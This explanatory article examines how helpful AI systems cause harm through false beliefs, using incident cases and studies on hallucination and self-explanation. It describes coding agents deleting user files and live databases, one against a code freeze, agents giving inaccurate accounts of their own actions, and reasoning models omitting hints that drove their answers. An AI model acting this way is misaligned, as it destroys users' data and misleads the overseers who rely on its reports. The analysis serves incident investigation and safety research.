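# Documented harms from helpful AI systems acting on false beliefs

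## What counts as harm from a helpful system's false belief

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm while working towards what their users want. This can happen when a system relies on a false belief about the world and gives advice, writes a record or takes an action that would have been harmless if the belief were true. Nobody has to intend the harm, and the system may work as its makers hoped until it makes the error.

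Some of these systems are chatbots, programs that only answer messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, software that learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Others are agents, AI models with tools that let them run commands, change files or call other services. A reader can disbelieve a chatbot, but an agent's error may take effect before anyone can step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, treats this difference as a hazard in its own right. Many agents write and run software, which programmers usually keep in two copies. Customers use the live copy, called production, and programmers test changes on the other, called staging. A command that is harmless in staging can delete real customers' records in production.

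A hallucination is fluent output that neither the source material nor the facts support, such as a legal brief's citation of a nonexistent precedent. An assistant can also hold a false belief without hallucinating, as when it correctly reads an out-of-date price list and so gets the price wrong.

The main cases differ in what people lost or stood to lose. Money was at stake when an airline's chatbot misstated the refund rule for bereaved passengers. In two other cases, coding agents deleted data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records from press reports that an agent made by Replit, a software-building platform, deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that another agent, while working on a staging task, wiped the production database of the software company PocketOS. Two cases concern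 health. One is a bromide poisoning that followed a chatbot's advice, and the other involves speech-recognition software that put words nobody had said into medical and care records. Machine translation that garbles an asylum claim can put the applicant's liberty at risk. A pedestrian was physically injured when a robotaxi run by the company Cruise misread a collision and dragged her along the road.

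### What "belief" means for a machine

A false belief here means a wrong representation of the world that guided a system's output or action. The term implies nothing about inner experience. It also applies to systems that don't use language, such as a driverless car's software, which represents the car's surroundings and uses that representation to steer.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) holds that a belief is defective if it is not true, while other kinds of representation have other standards of correctness. For example, a chatbot makes no error by inventing a murder for a story, but it does if it reports the same murder as news.

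Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, disagree with sceptics who say that a language model cannot know or believe anything because it only predicts text. They think this argument confuses the goal of a system's training with the means by which the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction rather than accuracy, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because doing so helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does this. To settle the question, they would look inside the model for a mechanism by which it tags a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and then uses the tag to work out what to write. They judge a candidate mechanism by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all of which come in degrees.

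The same question can be put from the outside. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 different requests that all turned on one unknown fact. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, some for a bet at stated odds. They then tried to sum up the model's state on each case in one number, z, between 0 and 1, and to predict from that number the answers they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

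log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

so that with a positive β the model becomes more likely to act as z rises, and tips from "no" to "yes" where the right-hand side crosses zero. For highly capable models the single number did well. It put the held-back answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, and accounted for some 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in them. Weaker models scored much lower.

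That result supports a modest use of the word "belief". It concerns questions with two possible answers, and it shows that the concept of belief helps an observer predict what a capable model will do, which is all that an account of an accident requires. The equation also separates how strongly a system holds a belief from how strong the belief must be before the system acts on it. An assistant could be rightly unsure which of two files is the spare and still delete one, because it needs too little confidence to delete a file.

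Investigators of real accidents seldom have sixteen parallel answers to compare or access to the model's internals. They have to infer what the system believed from what it wrote, what it did and what its logs contain, and the evidence for that inference is stronger in some cases than in others.

### What "helpful" means, and what it leaves out

Here, a helpful system is one that shows no sign of an aim that conflicts with the user's, even if it is careless, badly informed or unfit for the job. When nobody gives the system moment-to-moment instructions, as with a driverless car, the operator's aims count instead of the user's.

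In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction. They call it a mistake when an AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. In their example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance, and causes a power cut.

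Misuse, outside attacks and misalignment can also cause harm, but they need different remedies. In misuse, a person deliberately directs an AI system to do harm, such as a hacker attacking critical infrastructure. In an outside attack, someone other than the user subverts the system, for instance through a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a web page or database that the agent reads. A misaligned system pursues an unwanted goal and causes harm knowingly. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong.

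These categories overlap. A prompt injection can work by planting a false belief, such as that a payment request comes from the user's employer. Such a case still belongs with the attacks, because an adversary chose the error and will choose another once somebody fixes this one. Shah and colleagues say outright that their areas overlap. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for a public archive of reported AI harms, also allows for overlap. It treats misuse, failure and security as ways of looking at an event, and one event may need more than one of them.

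Shah and colleagues define mistakes but set them aside. They argue that because mistakes involve no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on a machine's mistakes as on a person's. That may be right for their subject, harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity. A lost database or a single poisoning is far smaller, and the rarity of catastrophes is weak evidence of how often such losses occur.

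### The working test

A harm counts as caused by a helpful system's false belief if the act would have been harmless and what the user wanted had the belief been true. Otherwise, something else was wrong, either in addition to the false belief or instead of it.

In an invented example, a woman has two bookings at the same hotel in Lisbon, one for 3 May and one for 31 May. The later trip is with her sister, who can no longer travel, so she tells her digital assistant to cancel "the booking with my sister". The assistant mistakes the 3 May booking for the trip with her sister and cancels it. The hotel sells the room to someone else and keeps her deposit. This counts as harm from a helpful system's false belief because the cancellation would have been exactly what she asked for if the 3 May trip had been the one with her sister.

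Small changes to the story affect whether it counts as harm from a helpful system's false belief. Suppose she had added, "Show me before you cancel anything." Cancelling without showing her would then violate her instruction even if the assistant had the right booking, so the false belief would explain only part of what went wrong. The Replit deletion raises this difficulty, since the agent had reportedly received repeated instructions to change nothing. Or suppose the assistant had identified both trips correctly and cancelled the wrong one because its maker earns a commission on new bookings. Then no false belief would have caused the harm, and the system would not have been helpful in the relevant sense.

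Statements also count as acts. If the assistant cancels the right booking but tells her a refund is coming when the hotel gives none, she may spend money she does not have. The statement would have done no harm if it had been true.

Almost any accident passes the test if the belief is vague enough. "The assistant believed that cancelling would do no harm" is false whenever cancelling caused unforeseen harm, but it doesn't explain why the harm happened. The belief has to be a particular claim, such as "the 3 May booking is the trip with the sister", and there has to be evidence in the output, the logs or the sequence of actions that the system relied on it. A single accident may also rest on several false beliefs. If the assistant had also believed the cancellation was reversible, that claim would have to be tested separately.

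Incident researchers use different tests of cause, which establish that an AI system contributed to a harm but not why. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly requires a clear chain of events from the AI's behaviour to the harm. A fraud that depends on a faked video passes both tests, even though the tool that made the video may have worked as designed.

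### Three grades of evidence

Evidence about false beliefs comes in three grades, and an argument goes astray when it treats one as another.

The strongest cases are those in which harm actually happened. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves the term "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment, and calls merely potential harm a "hazard". Hoffmann and Frase also distinguish tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, which a third party can verify afterwards, from intangible harm, such as distress, over which reasonable people often disagree. The harm need not be large. Atherton and McGregor hold that a court filing that somebody had to correct may be enough, but mere annoyance is not.

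The next category is an error in a real record with no known injury. For example, a patient's file contains an invented sentence, or the Lisbon hotel has marked the wrong booking as cancelled and the date has not yet come. Atherton and McGregor would usually class a wrong answer that nobody relied on as an "issue", not an incident. They make an exception for near harm, where events were on course to do damage and something outside the system stopped them, as when a bank employee halts a transfer requested in a cloned voice. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, go further than the OECD and count any event that "did or could have caused harm" as an incident. "No known injury" does not mean "no injury", because a wrong line in a medical file may do damage years later, and nobody may trace the damage back to it.

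An error found only in a test is the weakest evidence of harm, and the AI Incident Database normally excludes such errors. Tests can, however, measure how often models give harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of the medical questions put to them. That figure does not show how many people would have asked such questions, believed the answers and been harmed. Reported accidents involve real injuries, but they cannot give a rate because nobody knows how many conversations caused no harm. A count of database entries is no substitute for a rate either. Hoffmann and Frase found that two leading collections both showed a steep rise in incidents but differed substantially in their totals, probably because they define and gather harms differently.

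The source matters as well as the grade. Atherton and McGregor state that their database records public allegations and does not adjudicate every fact, which is why "reportedly" appears so often in its entries. The OECD's incident monitor attaches machine-written summaries to its entries and warns that they do not represent the organisation's official views. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* also includes a machine-written explanation that mentions permanent data loss. But according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the data was back. In both accounts the agent deleted a live database, but they differ on how much harm remained after the recovery.

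## How to trace a harm back to a false belief

Accounts of the same accident often differ, as they do on how much data was lost in the Replit deletion. An investigator therefore has to establish what happened before asking what the system believed. The diagnosis has six steps.

1. Establish the record. Collect what the system received, what it put out and what changed as a result, in order of time.
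2. State the belief in one sentence, as a particular claim.
3. Apply the working test: had that sentence been true, would the act have been harmless and wanted?
4. Find the earliest point at which the system's own evidence failed to support the belief.
5. Ask which check was available at that point, and what it would have cost in time, money or bother to the user.
6. Name what let the error become harm, such as a missing backup or a hotel that resells a cancelled room within minutes.

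For a coding agent, most of the record is in its execution trace, which lists its commands, their results and the text it wrote in between. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) describes traces that are often hundreds of lines long, with calls to one tool nested inside calls to another.

Finding the earliest unsupported point takes the most care. An agent may reason well from an earlier mistake, so the command that did the damage is often not the original mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents built on language models, notes that a single failed step can cascade into the symptoms people eventually see. Knowing the outcome also makes the investigator's job harder, because only evidence the system had at the time counts for or against its belief.

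If a task can be run again, a researcher can test whether a suspected step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) presents a method that changes one step in a trace, reruns everything after it and checks whether the run now succeeds. On four sets of test tasks, including programming and looking up medical information, the method made a substantial fraction of failed runs succeed. Researchers can seldom do this after a real accident, because they can't put the customers, files and software back exactly as they were.

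### Six kinds of failure

The examples in this table extend the invented case of the assistant that cancels a hotel booking in Lisbon.

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input failure | The evidence that reached the system was missing, corrupted or out of its view | The bookings page loads only halfway, so the assistant sees one booking instead of two |
| Knowledge failure | The system lacked a relevant general fact, or had it wrong | The assistant takes the Portuguese word for Friday to mean Saturday |
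| Inference failure | The system drew a wrong conclusion from evidence that it had | Only the 31 May confirmation names the sister, but the assistant picks 3 May |
| Checking failure | The system could have tested the belief before acting, at small cost, and did not | Opening the booking would show the guests' names, but the assistant cancels without opening it |
| Reporting failure | The system told people something false about what it had done or what could be done | The assistant writes that the hotel has agreed to a refund, though the hotel has not replied |
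| Instruction violation | The system did what someone had told it not to do, whatever it believed about the facts | The user said to ask before cancelling, and the assistant cancels without asking |

Input, knowledge and inference failures explain where a false belief came from, and a checking failure explains why it lasted until the system acted on it. A reporting failure can mislead the people who were supposed to catch the error. An instruction violation may involve no false belief.

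*Diagnosing with Insights* instead sorts failures into those of reasoning, control flow and action. Some of its categories match the ones above. "Insufficient context", for example, means that the model's input lacks essential information, which is close to an input failure. Other categories have little to do with belief, such as when an agent stops before the job is finished or keeps going after it is done. An agent may also choose an action that contradicts its own reasoning, and could then cause harm even if the belief it wrote down was true. For this reason, it helps to read the agent's commands as well as its commentary.

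One case can show several kinds of failure because a harm usually needs several things to go wrong. The half-loaded page misleads the assistant, the assistant cancels the booking without opening it, and its promise of a refund then stops the user from ringing the hotel while the room is still free. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, assigned a single primary failure to each and warns that its figures therefore capture the failure closest to the harm rather than the whole chain. Which failure is recorded affects what gets fixed. If a programmer repairs only the bookings page, the assistant will still cancel without checking, and some other fault will mislead it next time.

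### Google's Gemini CLI, July 2025

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that people use by typing into a command line, apparently destroyed most of a folder of files belonging to Anuraag Gupta. Slashdot, quoting Mashable, describes Gupta as a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who was not a developer and was experimenting with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes the code. Gupta filed a bug report and published his own account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. An article on the technology site WinBuzzer, *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), sets out his technical analysis and is archived in the AI Incident Database.

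Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly answered that it could not rename a folder from inside it. It proposed creating a new folder, "anuraag_xyz project", and then moving the files there. The commands below follow that order, with invented file names and no folder paths.

| Command | What the agent took to happen | What happened, on Gupta's analysis |
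|---|---|---|
| `mkdir "anuraag_xyz project"` | Windows created the folder | The command failed and there was no folder |
| `move notes.txt "anuraag_xyz project"` | The notes went into the folder | The notes became a file named "anuraag_xyz project" |
| `move app.py "anuraag_xyz project"` | The program joined the notes | The program took the same name and replaced the notes |
| `move data.csv "anuraag_xyz project"` | The data joined them both | The data took the same name and replaced the program |

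The files were lost because of how the Windows `move` command handles its target. If the target is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. Otherwise, it uses the target as the file's new name, as the encyclopedia text in PrivacyTools' *move (command)* explains. The folder didn't exist, so the command gave every file the same name. Each file overwrote the one before it, and only the last survived.

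`move` normally asks before it overwrites a file, and this chain doesn't explain why it would not have asked here. Microsoft's *Move* lists an option that turns the prompt off and notes that a computer's settings may already enable it. The PrivacyTools text adds that the command doesn't ask when it runs from a batch script, a file of stored commands. WinBuzzer's article does not say whether any of this applied to Gupta's machine. His analysis fits the outcome, but it is one user's reconstruction. The file he attached to his bug report offers the best chance of confirming or refuting it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* calls that file a "purported record" of the full session.

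If Gupta's account is right, the false belief was that the folder "anuraag_xyz project" existed. It passes the working test because the same `move` commands would have done what he asked if the folder had existed. After the agent ran `mkdir`, the evidence already didn't support this belief, but the agent carried on as if the folder were there.

This was an inference failure if the agent received an error message from `mkdir` and treated it as success, or an input failure if the message never reached the agent. A missing message is a real possibility, since one programmer in the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's write-up, copied on frontpage, reported seeing coding agents that could not detect whether a terminal command had failed.

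In either case, the system also failed to check its work. Gupta points to the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the result of a change before relying on it. A quick command to list the folders would have shown that the new one was missing. Even a check after the first `move` would have been early enough, because at that stage one file had an odd name and nothing was lost. The failed command led to permanent damage because `move` has two meanings, there was no prompt and, apparently, there was no second copy.

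When Gupta could not find the folder, he asked the agent to undo its work. It tried to fetch the files from a folder that had never existed, then confessed, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It admitted to "gross incompetence" and said that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". Gupta concluded that nearly all the files had instead been overwritten. The agent was therefore guessing about the cause and was probably wrong about the result, which would make its confession a reporting failure as well.

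### Ranking the evidence

A complete log made at the time is the best evidence of what a system took to be true, because it records the inputs and commands before anyone has a reason to explain them. But the company that might be to blame often holds the log, and logs have gaps. The doctors who described the bromide poisoning had no log of the patient's conversations with ChatGPT.

An independent investigation ranks next. One with full access to the logs can be better evidence than the logs alone, because investigators can compare them with physical evidence and question the staff. A tribunal's findings are very good evidence of what a chatbot told a customer, since both sides had a chance to dispute it. But a tribunal can usually decide who is liable without learning why the chatbot gave that answer. Screenshots are weaker evidence. A genuine one shows real output, but the person who took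 it chose the moment and may have left out the request that produced the answer.

The model's own later account comes last. A language model generates each reply from the text it is given, which for an agent includes the conversation, its commands and any results. When a user asks "why did you do that?", the question is added to this text and the model generates a plausible continuation. It doesn't look up a stored record of the computation that chose the earlier command. The Replit agent's apology and the PocketOS agent's confession may sound frank, but they were generated in the same way.

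Programmers in the Hacker News discussion disagreed about how useful it is to ask an agent for its reasons. One said that the agent only imitates a human answering, and that its reply has no predictive power. Another replied that the agent can at least reread its own transcript, which may be very long and which some products don't show to the user. They can both be right, because anyone with the transcript can confirm an error message the agent quotes from it, but not the agent's description of its motives.

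### What experiments say about self-explanation

The best-known test of whether models report the real causes of their answers is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. It concerns reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the experiment and repeats its design on other models. A model first answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint added, for example that a professor favours one answer or that the answer key gives it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint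 tended to be longer than those that included it, so a detailed chain of thought is not evidence that the model has reported what caused its answer.

Young ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, the hint changed the answer 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates evidently depend heavily on how the researcher measures them, so a single figure is not a reliable guide to a real accident.

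In Young's study, a simple keyword search also found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, the hint appeared in 93 per cent of the chains of thought and in none of the final answers. Keyword counts are rough, as Young says, but a gap that large suggests that investigators should ask for the chain of thought as well as the final answer.

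Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took up the question of predictive power directly. They reasoned that if an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at guessing what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for instance, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's verdict and explanation. A second model then predicted the first one's verdict on a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Over 7,000 such pairs they calculated

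gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. If predictions rise from 80 to 85 per cent correct, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Their explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same verdict, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence that a model explaining itself has some advantage over an outside reader of the transcript.

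Yet 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

These studies support using a model's explanation as a lead when tracing an accident. Mayne and colleagues measured whether explanations reveal the criteria that a model applies across similar cases. An investigator wants to know what happened at one moment in one run, and a model can describe its general criteria well but still be wrong about that moment. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical that self-explanations reflect real introspection. It also warns against treating a single explanation as definitive, because a model's answers vary from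 run to run. An investigator can easily ask several times. If the answers differ, at most one can be right about the cause, and even if they agree, the investigator still has to find the error message in the log.

### Why incident databases give no rates

Public databases can show that an accident may have happened, who says so and which other cases resemble it, but they are less useful for finding its causes. The AI Incident Database bases its Replit entry on five press reports, and a machine classified the case as a lack of capability or robustness, which doesn't identify any belief. An entry may also blend separate events. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) has a machine-written summary that combines Gupta's lost files with a security flaw that could let an attacker steal data.

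Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

People want to know the number of harms per use, but the database supplies only the number of harms. If reports about coding agents double in a year, it is equally possible that the agents became twice as dangerous, that twice as many people used them, or that journalists became twice as interested in them. Mengesha and colleagues say that for most kinds of AI harm, usage figures do not exist or are not public.

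The share of harms that gets reported is also unknown, and it differs between groups. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, that only a very small fraction of press-reported incidents reaches the AI Incident Database, and that nearly all of those come from reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to American regulators, adds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. The number of press reports attached to an entry doesn't measure its importance either, because one volunteer may have submitted most of them. The Replit deletion has five reports and the Gemini deletion has one, but this is little evidence of which was worse.

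Mengesha and colleagues treat a database count as a lower limit on the true number of harms, which holds only to the extent that the recorded allegations are true. A single entry can also cover many conversations. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two conversations and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 described individual people, but others were far broader, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

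One proposed way around the missing numbers is to follow trends, because a bias that stays the same from year to year will largely cancel out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tried to compare incidents with usage for insurers, gives reasons to think this bias changes. Growing public attention to AI brings in more reports just as use is growing, so reports and use rise together even if the systems are no more dangerous. Later, as the systems become routine, a deleted folder may stop being news, and the number of reports can fall while people keep losing files.

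## Why language models guess when they do not know

A language model that lacks a fact can still give an answer, and the wording may give no sign that it is guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. The paper traces such answers to the first stage of a model's training, which produces guesses, and to later training and testing, which reward them.

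### Next-word training and rare facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word. The training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. To write, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

This works well where language follows a pattern. Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because the same rules recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no rule. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it could never learn to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

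A language model whose training data didn't include a person's birthday has still learned that a date follows "was born on". If it was trained well, it assigns a small probability to each of many dates, which reflects its uncertainty. But it has to pick one date, and "15 June" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 99 per cent or one in 365.

Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how often a model should guess wrong. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen most species only once has probably missed many others, and a text that mentions many birthdays only once has probably left many out. The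 estimate assumes that the facts are random and unrelated to one another. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that later empirical work largely confirms the estimate.

Rarity doesn't explain every error. Books and articles tend to be mentioned several times, in catalogues and on their authors' web pages, yet models often invent references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. A model can also be badly suited to a task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Language models handle text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and reached the right answer, one. The miscount is closer to an inference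 failure than to a knowledge failure like the birthday error, since the word was in the question. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

### From recognising errors to making them

The paper's central result links writing false statements to failing to recognise them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities do the sorting. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after pretraining on error-free text,

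error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

- The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. The 2 is there because valid statements make up only half of the test.
- V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. For a birthday it is tiny, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. For a yes-or-no question it is large, and the inequality then guarantees very little.
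- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and how often those statements really occur.

Calibration is agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down together would improve the model's predictions of the training text, and training is designed to make such improvements. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

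The inequality is easiest to check with a single unknown birthday. Suppose the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the test rejects every date. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, so the misclassification rate is one half. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The error rate must then be at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

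A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but its probabilities would no longer match the text it learned from, and δ would be large. So the theorem applies to a model that imitates its training text well, and doesn't show that a finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a list of stored answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

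### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output. Several of these methods reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage it. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. One of the nine was SWE-bench, a programming test in which a model's change to software either passes or fails.

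OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model on accuracy alone, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put the other model ahead.

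The general rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. With L = 0 the result is simply p, so any guess with some chance of being right beats silence. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets L = t/(1 − t). The expected score is then positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version has 3.)

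| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain where errors are more harmful. They tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the same safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to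 0.28.

Stating the rule reduced the guessing but did not stop it. When the rule amounted to a penalty of 3 or 9 for an error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by answering nothing, so they were overconfident even when the question stated the rule.

### What 2026 models score when errors cost points

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so the threshold for answering is 50 per cent. The published score is therefore the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the shares below are calculated from it and rounded. The column before the score includes partial answers as well as abstentions.

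| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partial | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The two versions are not directly comparable because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. In the original version, Gemini's score doubled between two releases while its accuracy fell by a point, according to figures Artificial Analysis gave in March 2026. The newer model declined to answer far more often when it would have been wrong. GPT-5.5, added in April, had the highest accuracy at the time but still gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions.

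On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score. When Fable 5.1 does not answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for Carbon. The scores depend heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. If 3 points were deducted for each one and both models' answers stayed the same, Fable 5.1 would score close to zero and Carbon about 45.

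A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate is not enough by itself. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that ranked far from the top on accuracy.

### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the bluntest objection, that a language model can do nothing but guess. It argues that because a model always generates text and can never withhold an answer, incentives change its style but do not remove its hallucinations. A model does generate "I don't know" in the same way as any other sentence. But generating those words instead of a wrong date spares the reader a false belief, and the scores above show that models differ enormously in how often they do this.

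*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that grading then increases it. It also attributes hallucination partly to training on human preferences, since raters may reward a confident, detailed answer whether or not it is correct. It disagrees with Kalai and colleagues mainly about whether models could eliminate hallucination by abstaining, but developers would have reason to change the grading either way.

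In post-training, evaluators often compare two answers and choose the better one instead of marking each right or wrong. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models this as a game in which an evaluator with imperfect knowledge of the answer tries to pick the better-informed system. Such comparisons can keep a system truthful when it has the relevant information. A system without that information still hallucinates, and the evaluator can't always tell that it is hallucinating.

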